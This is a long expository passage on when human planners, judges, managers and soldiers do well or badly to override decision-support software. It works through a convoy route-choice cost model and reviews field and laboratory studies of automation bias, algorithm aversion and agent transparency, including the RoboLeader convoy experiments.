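The ridge is faster on average when p, the chance of bogging in the valley, is above 5 per cent (120p > 6). Wrongly rejecting the valley route loses 6 minutes, while wrongly accepting it loses 114, the difference between 150 minutes through the valley and 36 along the ridge. The planner can therefore make up to 19 needless detours for each bogging she prevents before her overrides lose time overall.

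With these delays, the planner who overrode 24 recommendations and was right about only 4 still saves time overall. Her good overrides save 4 × 114 = 456 minutes and her needless ones lose 20 × 6 = 120, a net saving of 336 minutes across the 100 convoys. She made four times as many wrong choices as the software would have made alone, but nearly all of them lost only 6 minutes each.

Now suppose the software marks the valley no-go and proposes the ridge, while the planner thinks the ground is firm. The times are unchanged, so the valley is still worth taking only if the chance of bogging is below 5 per cent. She therefore needs to be more than 95 per cent sure that the ground will hold before she overrides "no-go", whereas a doubt of just over 5 per cent is enough to override "go".

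The planner's estimate should take the software's verdict into account. If trucks bog down on 2 per cent of the ground it marks as go, the odds of bogging are 1 to 49, and they have to reach 1 to 19 before the ridge is worth taking. A sign that is 2.6 times as likely on soft ground as on firm ground is enough, and standing water might be such a sign. If 80 per cent of the ground marked no-go would stop a truck, the odds start at 4 to 1, and a sign has to be 76 times as likely on firm ground as on soft to bring them down to 1 to 19. A driver's feeling about a field will rarely be evidence that strong, but fresh tracks from the same kind of truck with the same load might be.

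The threshold is the extra cost of the safer route divided by the cost of getting stuck:

p* = c / L

Here c is how much worse the ridge route is than a valley trip without bogging, and L is how much worse bogging makes the valley trip. Changing either one changes the threshold a lot.

| Situation | c (minutes) | L (minutes) | Ridge is better above |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recovery vehicle travels with the convoy | 6 | 30 | 20% |
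| The original example | 6 | 120 | 5% |
| Recovery takes twelve hours | 6 | 720 | 0.8% |
| Enemy fire can reach the ridge, a danger the commander equates with 12 minutes | 18 | 120 | 15% |
| A landslide lengthens the ridge trip to 90 minutes | 60 | 120 | 50% |

A deadline can matter more than any of these. If the supplies are useless after 35 minutes, trucks taking the ridge always arrive too late, so the valley is better unless they are certain to bog down there. With a 40-minute deadline, trucks taking the ridge always arrive on time, so the ridge is better even if the chance of bogging down in the valley is only 1 per cent.

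This all depends on the planner's estimate of p. A planner who says "10 per cent" whenever she feels uneasy will exceed a 5 per cent threshold every time and never use the valley. Near the threshold, it is often better to check the valley before choosing a route. At exactly 5 per cent, both routes take 36 minutes on average. If a reconnaissance unit could tell her for certain whether the trucks would bog down, she would use the valley 95 per cent of the time and the ridge otherwise, for an average of 30.3 minutes. The check is therefore worthwhile if it delays the convoy by less than 5.7 minutes. If the chance of bogging down were only 0.5 per cent, the check would justify a delay of only about half a minute.

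The planner's decision may also depend on how much blame she expects if it goes wrong, which doesn't affect the mission. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received an algorithm's recommendation in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases, a result consistent with judges expecting less blame for a mistake the algorithm had recommended. If a planner expects the same protection when trucks bog down on the recommended route, she may accept a 10 per cent chance of bogging even when avoiding it would be better for the mission.

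### Drivers who chose their own route

The field studies of whether overrides help come from civilian work, and the most relevant to a convoy are those of drivers. Noulas, Salnikov and colleagues describe 29 side-by-side journeys across London in February 2016 in *Developing and Deploying a Taxi Price Comparison Mobile App in the Wild*. One researcher took a black cab and the other took an Uber. The cab drivers had passed the Knowledge, a test of London's streets that takes about three years to study for. None of them used a navigation system, while the Uber drivers relied on one.

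The cabs were faster in 18 journeys and the Ubers in 7, with 4 ties. The cabs averaged 14.1 minutes and the Ubers 16.3. If the two services were equally fast, a split at least that favourable to the cabs would occur only about 2 per cent of the time, excluding ties. The cabs' advantage seemed greatest in the dense city centre, and their drivers were more likely to take side streets. But black cabs may also use bus lanes, and with only 29 journeys it's hard to say how much of the difference that explains.

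A much larger study found less support for drivers' judgement. In *Human Agency in Last Mile Delivery*, Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul (2025) analysed 1.4 million package deliveries in Shanghai over six months. They trained a model to predict travel times, computed the fastest order of stops, and compared it with the order the couriers chose. The median route had a predicted time 54 per cent longer than the optimum, and only about 6 per cent of routes matched or beat it. Couriers tended to go to the nearest stop next, even when this lengthened the whole round.

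This comparison favours the algorithm because the same model predicts the times for both routes. If a courier goes round a locked gate that isn't in the model, the detour counts as a mistake. The planner's ridge route would also count as a mistake, since it is six minutes slower on the software's map. But Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul also looked at actual times. If the couriers had been avoiding traffic that wasn't in the model, the routes with the biggest detours should have run faster than predicted, but the researchers found no such correlation. The couriers may have had other reasons for their detours, such as knowing when customers would be in. It is also unclear whether they saw a recommended order at all, so they may never have rejected the optimum that the study compares them with.

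Experience made the most difference on the worst routes. The median predicted time was 54 per cent over the optimum for couriers with more than 11 days at the company and 55 per cent for those with less. In the worst 1 per cent of routes, it was at least 4.4 times the optimum for the experienced couriers and 8.6 times for the newcomers. Eleven days is little time to gain experience, and Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul cite a 2019 study by Mao and colleagues in which drivers with more experience or local knowledge delivered faster.

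Li and Phillips studied delivery crews at a large soft drink company who had a planned sequence of stops. On routes with more customers, the crews were more likely to leave the sequence and to add distance by doing so. Ordering thirty stops is the kind of task software does best, and a person doing it in her head is at a disadvantage. A planner choosing between a valley and a ridge doesn't have that disadvantage, although she might if she tried to schedule forty trucks over both.

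Drivers themselves report much better results. TaxiPoint's *LOCAL KNOWLEDGE WINS* reports that in a survey of 1,601 British drivers by the RAC, a motoring organisation, 84 per cent of those who went against the sat-nav said they had benefited. However, each of them had to guess how long the other road would have taken. Drivers can learn more reliably from their mistakes on soft ground, because they can miss a delay of a few minutes but will notice when a truck sinks to its axles.

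People can also disagree with software because it is designed for a different aim from theirs. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *Algorithm Aversion* that drivers on a large Asian ridesharing platform were less likely to follow advice about where to go next when it conflicted with their own experience of that place and time. The advice was meant to make the whole system efficient, so a driver who ignored it could have been right about her own earnings.

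### Overrides of prices and risk scores

Retailers can run cleaner experiments because they can allow some overrides, block others and compare the profits. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override*, by Kesavan and Kushwaha, reports that merchants at a car parts retailer reduced profitability when they overrode the company's decision tool. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) let merchants at a spare parts chain change the forecasts that went into an inventory algorithm, and profit rose by 4.92 per cent on average compared with automation alone. The experiments differ in other ways too, but they fit the idea that people contribute more when they supply a missing fact than when they replace the software's answer.

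*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments at Zalando, an online fashion retailer where an algorithm sets prices and managers can override them. The first covered 32,000 products in 12 countries. It included only overrides that a company metric had predicted would do badly, and blocking them raised profit. In the second, with 650,000 products in 8 countries, blocking every override reduced revenue and had no significant effect on profit, but the overrides that the metric had predicted would do well increased profit. The managers evidently knew something about certain products, and the company could partly predict which ones before seeing any sales.

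Some overrides have little to do with knowledge. In a study of the fashion chain Zara described by IESE, a business school, most managers were more likely to override a pricing tool when it gave them too many recommendations to check. When Zara gave managers clearer feedback on the revenue they had earned, those who had overridden the tool most began to follow it more. Walton College's *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* reports that people who adjust AI demand forecasts tend to lower those that are too high and raise those that are too low, but can also overreact.

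Courts provide the best evidence on how much individuals differ. *Man and machine* (2026) reviews laboratory work by Green and Chen in which people given an algorithm's advice about defendants predicted more accurately than people without it, but less accurately than the algorithm alone. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang examined whether this was also true of real judges in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), using 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large American city. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12 per cent of the recommendations to release and 54 per cent of those to detain.

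A judge who releases fewer people will see less misconduct without being any better at predicting it. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved while releasing the same share of defendants. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done, so they estimated it from the nearly random assignment of cases to strict and lenient judges. On average, the overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. Nearly 70 per cent of the judges made overrides that were no better than random. Ninety per cent of all the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 per cent beat it.

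The better judges had about as many years of experience as the others. This may be because a judge never learns how the people she detained would have behaved, so even after years on the bench she has feedback only on the people she released. Similarly, a driver who always avoids a valley after rain never learns whether it was passable.

The better judges seem to have done better because they used facts the algorithm lacked. Angelova and colleagues built a statistical model of each judge, using only information the algorithm also had, much as Goldberg had modeled 29 clinicians from their own diagnoses in 1970. Goldberg's models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians, apparently because people apply their own rules inconsistently. The worse judges were also less accurate than their models, so what they added was mostly noise, but the better judges were more accurate than theirs.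 In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to a defendant's mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the worse judges gave more to demographic factors such as race.

A planner on familiar ground should do better than most bail judges. In Shanteau's review, court judges were among the professionals who performed poorly, and soil judges were among those who performed well. A driver's prediction about mud is closer to a soil judge's work, while an officer's prediction of an ambush is closer to a bail judge's.

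The worse judges also overreacted to striking events. After hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for serious violence while on release, they detained more low-risk people, with no detectable change in misconduct. A planner who has just heard that a convoy bogged down in another valley could make the same mistake. The news justifies taking the ridge only if the two valleys share something relevant, such as the same soil or last night's storm.

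## What do people do when a route planner is sometimes wrong?

Even a planner who is good at judging terrain has to decide whether to reject each recommendation. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes two US Army experiments in which people made this decision for a simulated convoy. The software's suggestions were right two-thirds of the time, and participants had enough information to identify the wrong ones.

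### Eighteen suggestions, six of them wrong

Each participant supervised a convoy of three vehicles moving through a simulated city: their own crewed vehicle, a driverless ground vehicle and a drone. The convoy followed a planned route on a map, where icons marked possible trouble such as a roadside bomb, dense fog or heavy traffic. When the convoy came near an icon, a program called RoboLeader suggested a detour. The participant could accept it or stay on the planned route. The software acted only on approval, which is the third of the five degrees of control described earlier.

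Each session had three half-hour scenarios with six suggestions apiece, for a total of 12 right suggestions and 6 wrong ones. Participants could tell them apart by reading text messages in which a commander confirmed the trouble on the map or reported that it had cleared. Anyone who had read that the road ahead was clear should have rejected the detour. But messages arrived about every 30 seconds, and some were meant for other units. Participants also had to answer the commander's questions and click on armed people in the camera views.

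Sixty people, with an average age of 21, completed each experiment. Wright and colleagues recruited them through the University of Central Florida and, after about an hour and a half of training and a test, randomly assigned them to three groups of 20. One group got only RoboLeader's recommendation of a new route. Another also got the reason, such as a potential roadside bomb. The third got the reason and the number of hours since RoboLeader had received the report behind it.

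The groups therefore differed in transparency, which means how far an interface shows what the software intends, why, and with what certainty. The design follows a model that Chen and other Army researchers published in 2014, the situation-awareness-based agent transparency model. It builds on Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which a person notices what is around her, understands what it means and predicts what will happen next. The model pairs each of these steps with a kind of information:

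- Level 1 is what the software is trying to do. (Send the trucks to the forward site through the valley.)
- Level 2 is why. (The valley is six minutes faster than the ridge if the soil is dry.)
- Level 3 is what the software expects to happen, and how sure it is. (The trip will take 30 minutes, with one chance in ten that it takes two hours.)

RoboLeader's reasons belong to Level 2. The age of a report is relevant to certainty, which belongs to Level 3, but RoboLeader provided no estimate of its own certainty.

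The two experiments differed in what participants knew about the detour. In the first, icons appeared only on the planned route, and the researchers told participants that the detour was at least as safe. In the second, icons appeared on both routes, so RoboLeader gave longer reasons that listed every hazard and marked its weight in the recommendation as high, medium or low.

The table gives each group's average. The total acceptances column is calculated from the two before it. A group that relied on RoboLeader exactly as often as it was right would have had 12 total acceptances.

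| What participants saw | Wrong suggestions accepted (of 6) | Right suggestions rejected (of 12) | All suggestions accepted (of 18) | Decision time (seconds) | Trust (12 to 84) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards on planned route, no reason | 3.25 | 0.85 | 14.4 | 7.6 | 58.6 |
| Hazards on planned route, reason | 1.14 | 1.10 | 12.0 | 7.5 | 54.4 |
| Hazards on planned route, reason and time | 2.65 | 0.75 | 13.9 | 8.1 | 61.6 |
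| Hazards on both routes, no reason | 1.00 | 3.75 | 9.3 | 10.9 | 51.0 |
| Hazards on both routes, reason | 0.90 | 3.80 | 9.1 | 12.5 | 51.8 |
| Hazards on both routes, reason and time | 1.50 | 3.10 | 10.4 | 12.5 | 52.0 |

Wright and colleagues give slightly lower figures for incorrect rejections in the first experiment (0.75, 0.93 and 0.34) when they compare it with the second, but the pattern is the same with either set.

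### Why a reason helped

In the first experiment, participants who got no reason accepted more than half of the wrong suggestions, about as many as if they had tossed a coin. Those who got a reason accepted fewer than one in five. They rejected only slightly more of the right suggestions, and that difference could easily be chance. So they were better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, not just more willing to reject them. Of the eight participants who accepted all six wrong suggestions, six were in the group without reasons.

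It is a little odd that the reason helped so much, since the icon on the map already showed the hazard. The words "potential IED" (an improvised bomb) beside a suggestion may have prompted people to check the commander's messages for that hazard, while people told only that a new route was available had to remember to check. Wright and colleagues similarly argue that the reason kept people engaged in the decision. It did not slow them down, since both groups took about seven and a half seconds.

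The group that used RoboLeader best also trusted it least. That group's average trust score was 54.4, compared with 61.6 for the group that was also given the time, and only the difference between those two groups was statistically significant. An army that chose between route planner displays by asking staff how much they trusted the planner could therefore pick the worse display.

### Why the time of the report hurt

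Adding the time of the report raised incorrect acceptances from 1.14 to 2.65, most of the way back to the level when no reason was given. Yet a planner would normally want to know the time, because a bomb reported an hour ago is more worrying than one reported yesterday.

The researchers had told participants what the time meant but not how to use it, such as whether a four-hour-old report was too old to act on. Wright and colleagues think this ambiguity led people to defer to RoboLeader. This explanation is an inference, because they didn't ask participants how they had interpreted the times, but other results fit it. The group that saw times answered more questions correctly about objects and people around the convoy than the group that saw reasons alone, and reported feeling less hurried. Perhaps they left more of the routing to RoboLeader and gave more attention to other tasks.

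The time did not confuse everyone. Twelve people in the first experiment got all 18 decisions right, and six of them were in the group that saw the time. An instruction such as "ignore any report older than the commander's last message" might have helped the others, but the experiment did not include one.

Another Army study found that people can struggle to use additional information. In *The Effect of Information Level on Human-Agent Interaction for Route Planning*, Wright, Boyce and colleagues (2015) had participants choose among three route segments each time a team of soldiers on foot reached a checkpoint. The soldiers had to arrive with enough energy left, and in a second experiment they also had a robot with its own fuel and battery. Some participants saw only a map with colours for difficulty, some also saw the resources each segment would use, and some got predictions as well. People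 with the least information decided fastest. With the most information and a robot to manage, participants disagreed about which source was most useful, and many preferred sources that were unsuitable for the task. In that condition, those who failed the mission took longer to choose than those who succeeded.

### Which mistake matters more

Wright and colleagues count a wrong acceptance and a wrong rejection as one mistake each, and by that count the reason clearly helped. But the two mistakes would have had very different consequences on a real road. In the first experiment, someone who wrongly accepted a detour left a road the commander had declared clear for one at least as safe, while someone who wrongly rejected a detour drove towards a confirmed hazard.

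In the earlier example of the valley and the ridge, a needless detour loses 6 minutes and staying on a bad road loses 114. By this rough measure, the average participant would have lost 116 minutes over the session without reasons, 132 with reasons, and 101 with reasons and times. These totals depend mostly on the small differences in incorrect rejections, which may be due to chance, so they don't show that reasons did harm. They do show that the benefit can disappear when mistakes are weighted by the time they would realistically lose.

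This also makes it easier to defend the participants who were given no reasons. They accepted an average of 14.4 suggestions when only 12 were right, which meets the usual definition of automation bias. But they knew nothing about the detour except that they had been assured it was safe, and Wright and colleagues concede that this left them no strong reason to reject it. A tired driver who accepts every such detour will make some unnecessary trips but will avoid every bomb that RoboLeader has information about.

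### When people could see both routes

The second experiment is closer to military planning, because a planner usually knows something about both of the routes she is comparing. In that experiment, the reasons made almost no difference. Participants accepted about one wrong suggestion in six with or without them, and the rise to 1.50 among those who saw times was small enough to be due to chance.

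One cause is that there was little room for improvement. With hazards marked on both routes, people who were given no reason for the suggestions accepted only 1.00 wrong ones on average, compared with 3.25 in the first experiment. But they were no better at judging the suggestions. They rejected more of the wrong ones (83 per cent, compared with 46 per cent) but also more of the right ones (31 per cent, compared with 7 per cent). On average they accepted 9.3 of the 18 suggestions, which was too few, while the comparable group in the first experiment accepted too many.

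Wright and colleagues suggest that the way the map presented the choice may explain this. The planned route had one icon and the detour had two, so participants had more reasons to reject the detour than to take it. They cite 1993 work by the psychologist Shafir on how people choose or reject options based on the reasons they can find for each. A terrain display could have the same effect. If it lists fog and a steep bend on the ridge but only soft ground in the valley, a planner may reject the ridge because it has two warnings, even though the soft ground is much more likely to stop a truck.

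The longer messages also took more effort to use, and decisions took three to five seconds longer than in the first experiment. Among people who got reasons, wrong decisions took about 15 seconds and right ones about 12, which suggests that they were struggling to combine the information rather than approving suggestions without thought. RoboLeader's weights of high, medium and low did not prevent this difficulty.

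Participants in the second experiment averaged 4.6 to 4.8 mistakes in total, compared with 2.3 to 3.9 in the first. Someone who accepted every suggestion would have made 6. The second experiment changed both the icons and the messages and used new participants, so the comparison doesn't show that people should know less about the alternative route. Wright and colleagues warn against treating it as a fair test of how much information is best. It is safer to conclude that a reason helps when people lack a way to check a suggestion, and adds little when they already have more to check than they can easily combine.

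In the second experiment, people who scored low on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation caught more of the wrong suggestions when they could examine the reasons for them. People with better working memory, the ability to hold several things in mind at once, also accepted fewer wrong suggestions. Neither difference appeared in the first experiment, where the ability to rotate objects in the mind mattered more. The researchers tested many such traits against many outcomes, so some of these links are probably due to chance.

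Two other publications describe experiments from the Army report, so their agreement with it doesn't count as replication. *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Automation Bias* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2016) covers the first experiment, and *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior* (Wright, 2016) covers both.

### What the help was for

RoboLeader was meant to reduce participants' workload, and they were checking it while doing other work. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2013) measured how much it helped in *The Effects of Level of Autonomy on Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-Robot Control*. Thirty people each led a convoy three times. They did everything by hand in one run. In another, RoboLeader kept the vehicles the right distance apart, and in another it also suggested new routes for them to approve.

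Participants spotted 54.6 per cent of the armed people and vehicles they passed when they worked by hand, 65.3 per cent when RoboLeader handled the spacing, and 63.5 per cent when it also suggested routes. Across the same three conditions, the workload they reported fell from 69 to 55 to 47. Adding route suggestions therefore made the job feel easier but did not help participants spot more threats.

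The best amount of help depended on how well people could orient themselves. Those who were good at it spotted the most when RoboLeader handled only the spacing, and spotted less when it also suggested routes. Those who were weaker at it improved with each increase in help. A staff that chooses one setting for everyone may therefore be giving its best map readers too much help.

The 2013 study measured threats spotted, awareness and workload, but not how often people approved bad routes. Its results explain why a busy crew would want a route planner and why they might not check it closely. A lighter workload helps people catch errors only if they use some of their spare attention to check the route, and the group that saw report times in the later experiment seems to have used it on the surroundings.

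### Knowing that the software makes mistakes

Participants in *Decision Support Systems for Route Planning* checked the work of four simulated tools that allocated delivery trucks to long-distance routes, with accuracy ranging from 40 to 100 per cent. They rightly trusted the less accurate tools less, so they had little need of the common remedy for overreliance, which is to warn people that software is fallible. They still did worse at checking the allocations whenever the tool was less than perfect.

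Part of that drop may come from the task itself, because a person checking a perfect tool can do well by approving everything. But the result also fits what happened with RoboLeader. A planner who knows that a tool is wrong 40 per cent of the time has a reason to check every route but doesn't know which ones are bad. The researchers suggest that people may have anchored on the wrong answer, starting from the tool's allocation and adjusting too little.

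They also compared giving people no explanation of how the tool worked with giving them a short text, a flowchart, or annotated tables. People understood the short text best, preferred it, and trusted the tool most when they had it, though more trust is only a benefit if the tool is trustworthy. Participants who rated themselves as more experienced with path planning and AI algorithms checked the allocations less accurately, but these self-ratings may reflect confidence more than skill.

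An experiment with airline pilots showed the influence of a computer's suggestion more directly. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (1994), Layton, Smith and McCoy had 30 pilots reroute flights around bad weather with different versions of a planning tool. One version worked out the consequences of routes the pilots sketched, while another suggested a route at the start. Some of the suggested routes were poor because the computer's model left out something important, such as the uncertainty of the weather forecast. Pilots who saw such a route early were more likely to choose it and tended to explore fewer alternatives.

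The pilots were professionals doing something close to their own job, so the result is harder to dismiss than one from students. They were free to reject the computer's route in every version, but the versions differed in whether the pilots had thought about the weather before they saw that route. The planner with the valley route on her screen is in the same position as the pilots who saw a suggestion first. If she had marked her own preferred route before the software displayed its answer, she would at least have had the ridge to compare with it.

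### A person and a machine that disagree

On a real staff, a sergeant who drove the road last week may recommend a different route than the software does. Researchers have studied this situation with a program called Convoy Leader, in which a participant picks a convoy route after getting conflicting advice from a human adviser and an automated tool. In *Human-Human Reliance in the Context of Automation* (2011), Lyons and Stokes used the program to vary the danger of attack and found that people followed the human adviser less often when the danger was high.

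That could be a mistake, because an attack depends on what an opponent intends, and a person with recent local knowledge may have heard something that no map contains. But the finding describes what 40 people did with two invented advisers, and does not establish which adviser they should have followed.

*Leading the Convoy* used the same method to compare 126 undergraduates (average age 19) with 29 members of US special operations forces (average age 38). Participants could take the tool's route, the human adviser's route, or one that neither had recommended. A significantly larger share of the special operations group chose the unrecommended route. That group was also somewhat less likely to follow the tool, but this difference could be due to chance. The two groups followed the human adviser at about the same rate.

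The soldiers also rated the situation as less risky than the students did (3.1 on average, compared with 4.5) and their workload as lower (32, compared with 46). People who feel less threatened and less busy can more easily work out their own answer, so the difference in choices may come partly from calm rather than better knowledge of routes. The two groups also differed in age, selection and years of service, and 29 people is a small sample.

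The comparison shows whom people relied on, but not whether they chose well. The unrecommended route might have been the best of the three, and experienced soldiers might have recognised this when students did not. It might equally have been slower and more dangerous than the others. Either way, the result is a good reason not to assume that an experiment on students predicts what soldiers will do. If experienced people are readier to reject all the advice they get, a display designed to reduce overreliance in students could lead them to reject advice they should follow.

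### From the simulator to a planning staff

The RoboLeader experiments test one skill well, which is using a fact that contradicts the software. The commander's message that a road is clear is much like the engineer's report that a bridge is down, because it is decisive and RoboLeader's suggestion doesn't reflect it. People missed such facts surprisingly often, even though they were on the screen.

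These experiments did not test local expertise, such as remembering that a field goes soft in March or noticing the colour of the grass. The participants had never seen the simulated city before, and most of what a driver knows about ground cannot be shown with an icon. The researchers also decided in advance which suggestions were wrong. That made scoring simple, but it excluded cases in which the valley and the ridge are both defensible and a planner rejects the suggested route because her commander cares more about danger than speed. Targeting experiments have used soldiers, who are more relevant participants, but they involve a different kind of decision.

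Participants had 15 seconds to acknowledge a suggestion, but the simulation then paused until they decided. They were under less time pressure than they would have faced in a real convoy, which would have kept moving. Their decisions also had only minor consequences, and the researchers had to dismiss five volunteers across the two experiments for falling asleep.

The error rate may matter most. RoboLeader was wrong one time in three, and few armies would keep a route planner that was wrong that often. The software in the earlier example was wrong in 5 recommendations out of 100. If planners using it rejected suggestions at the same rates as participants who got reasons in the first experiment, they would catch 4 of the 5 errors and reject about 9 sound routes. At the rates for such participants in the second experiment, they would also catch 4 errors but reject about 30 sound routes.

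Planners would probably not keep rejecting routes at those rates. Wright and colleagues cite earlier research in which consistently reliable automation made people more likely to trust it too much. A staff that had seen fifty good routes in a row would therefore reject fewer sound ones and miss more errors. If 5 in 100 recommendations were wrong, a planner might use the software for weeks before seeing an error, while participants in these experiments saw one about every quarter of an hour.

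## Do soldiers overrule software too little or too much?

Most of the evidence so far comes from students and other volunteers who don't plan military operations. Two studies published in 2026 tested people closer to that work: cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and Israeli military personnel. Both studies used targeting tasks, in which software identifies an object or recommends a strike. In both, participants deferred to the software less than reports from recent wars suggest.

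To judge whether soldiers override software too little or too much, researchers need to measure both how often soldiers accept wrong recommendations (incorrect acceptance) and how often they reject correct ones (incorrect rejection). If researchers measured only incorrect acceptance, a soldier who ignored the software altogether would appear to make no errors.

### Cadets, civilians and aircraft

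In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 West Point cadets to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education, who had done the same task.

Participants learned to recognise aircraft by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They practised on five examples with feedback, then classified ten more under a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds, with parts of each picture obscured. After each answer, a "team member" usually offered an opinion. The researchers randomly varied whether this adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had been extensively tested or was still in testing, and whether its opinion was right. Participants could then keep or change their answer.

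This before-and-after design records what people thought before they got advice. Someone who accepted a RoboLeader detour might have chosen it anyway, but a cadet who changes an aircraft's label from "friendly" to "enemy" after getting advice has probably responded to the adviser.

The results look quite different depending on which trials go into the percentage.

| Measure | Percentage of what | Public | Cadets |
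|---|---|---|---|
| Changed answer (summary tables) | All trials with advice | 23% | 14% |
| Changed answer (main text) | Not stated | 11.6% | 6.5% |
| Changed to match wrong AI advice | Easy trials with AI advice, right or wrong | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Changed to match wrong AI advice, adjusted | Easy trials with wrong AI advice | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not change when AI advice was right | Easy trials with AI advice, right or wrong | 45.1% | 44.4% |

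Kahn and colleagues give different rates for changing an answer in the summary tables and the main text, and do not explain why. By either set of rates, the cadets changed their answers about 60 per cent as often as the public did.

The adjusted figures are the most useful for wrong advice because they exclude trials with no wrong advice to follow. They also account for differences in age, sex, practice scores and background in AI. In these figures, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. The cadets did so only 20 times in all, so the exact rate is uncertain.

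The cadets were also much better at the task. They correctly identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft, while the public identified 52 per cent, which is close to chance. A person who is guessing has little reason to keep her first answer, so it seems unfair to call her biased for taking advice. The gap between the groups remained after the adjustment for practice scores, but five practice aircraft are a crude measure of skill. The cadets may have resisted wrong advice partly because they could see the right answer.

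### Did the cadets reject good advice?

Kahn and colleagues label the last row of the table "algorithm aversion" and conclude that it was far more common than automation bias in both groups, but their counts are not consistent with this. The cadets had 516 easy trials with AI advice, and since the researchers varied its accuracy at random, the advice should have been correct in about 258 of them. They count 229 rejections of correct advice. But a cadet can reject correct advice only if her own answer was wrong, and even if the cadets had guessed every aircraft, they would have been wrong in only about 129 of those 258 trials. Many of the 229 must therefore be cases in which a cadet had the right answer, learned that the software agreed, and kept it.

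The true rate of rejection could be high or low, so the study gives a reasonable estimate of one of the two rates and almost no information about the other. Kahn and colleagues also caution that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, not because they distrust the software.

The cadets paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was than to whether it was human. According to the main text, they changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time for a well-tested adviser and 4.6 per cent for one still in testing. They did so 6.5 per cent of the time for an AI adviser and 6.1 per cent for a human one, a difference that could easily be chance. The public did not respond to either distinction.

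Kahn and colleagues read this as a sign that the cadets' trust was well calibrated. The habit is sensible, because a planner should care more about whether anyone has tested her route software on peat than about whether a route comes from a program or a sergeant. In the experiment, however, the adviser described as well tested was no more accurate than the other one, so the cadets were relying on a label that had no bearing on accuracy. Their habit would help them only where someone had actually done the testing.

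It is also hard to tell how much of the difference between the groups is due to West Point. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025, by which time AI tools had become much more familiar. Kahn and colleagues argue, correctly, that recognising an aircraft requires no knowledge of technology, but deciding whether to believe an AI about it might. The cadets also differed from the public in nationality, selection and probably motivation.

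### Strikes that software recommends

In two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross tested how soldiers respond to software when lives are at stake (*Black Box Warfare*, *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2026). They built a close replica of a real targeting system and compared decisions based on its intelligence with decisions based on intelligence from human officers.

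*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human officers. The difference was greatest when they expected high collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians and their property. It disappeared when the researchers supplied more detailed information. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

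The researchers call the result algorithm aversion, but they measured a preference for officers over software. That preference is a mistake if the software is at least as reliable as the officers. It may be reasonable if participants assumed that an officer had checked things the software could not check.

Whether people approve a strike also depends on more than how they judge the intelligence, including traits that don't make them better judges of whether the software is right. According to a reader's summary of the paper's tables, posted in a comment on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the traits associated with more approvals included vengefulness towards the adversary, being male and conservative politics.

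More information made the Israeli participants more willing to accept the software's recommendations, but it made participants in the first RoboLeader experiment less willing. The likely explanation is that the Israelis were wary of the software at first, while the RoboLeader participants accepted its recommendations readily, and the extra information gave both groups something to judge besides the source. Unlike the RoboLeader results, the smaller gap between software and officers in the Israeli study does not show that anyone made better choices.

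Distrust of software can make soldiers more cautious about strikes, but it can also kill people. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets without requiring them, as Shereshevsky points out, so a soldier who has doubts can decline, and no one dies as a direct result. In 1988, however, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output in favour of their own wrong judgement. Believing the software would have been the cautious course. A planner who distrusts a "no-go" marking and sends trucks across the ground anyway is making the same kind of choice as the crew did.

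### Labels that made no difference

An Australian experiment found that trainee officers neither trusted software too much nor preferred human advice. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues had 81 trainees operate a simulated remote gun. Each trainee watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger approached a friendly soldier and produced either a weapon or a harmless object, such as a camera, and had to decide whether to shoot. Some clips had correct labels like those of image-recognition software, some had wrong labels and some had none.

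The labels made no significant difference for the 54 of the trainees who saw clear footage. The researchers suspected that the picture was too clear for labels to matter, so they darkened and blurred it for another 27 trainees. The share of right decisions fell from 77.6 to 69.4 per cent, but the labels still had no significant effect. On the blurred footage, trainees did slightly better with wrong labels (72.2 per cent) than with correct ones (69.4 per cent).

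The second round had only 27 people, so it could have missed a real effect. For one type of blurred clip, the researchers' model estimated that people had an 87 per cent chance of deciding correctly with a wrong label and a 70 per cent chance with no label, but even that difference was not statistically significant.

The trainees could have used help identifying one of the objects, an oddly shaped camera that many of them seem to have mistaken for a weapon. For one type of clear clip, the modelled chance of a correct decision was 94 per cent when the stranger held a rifle and 32 per cent when he held the camera. The model estimates a single label effect for a series of clips, so it cannot show whether a correct label helped with the camera in particular. Trainees were usually confident in their decisions even when wrong, and were more confident with the blurred footage than with the clear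 footage.

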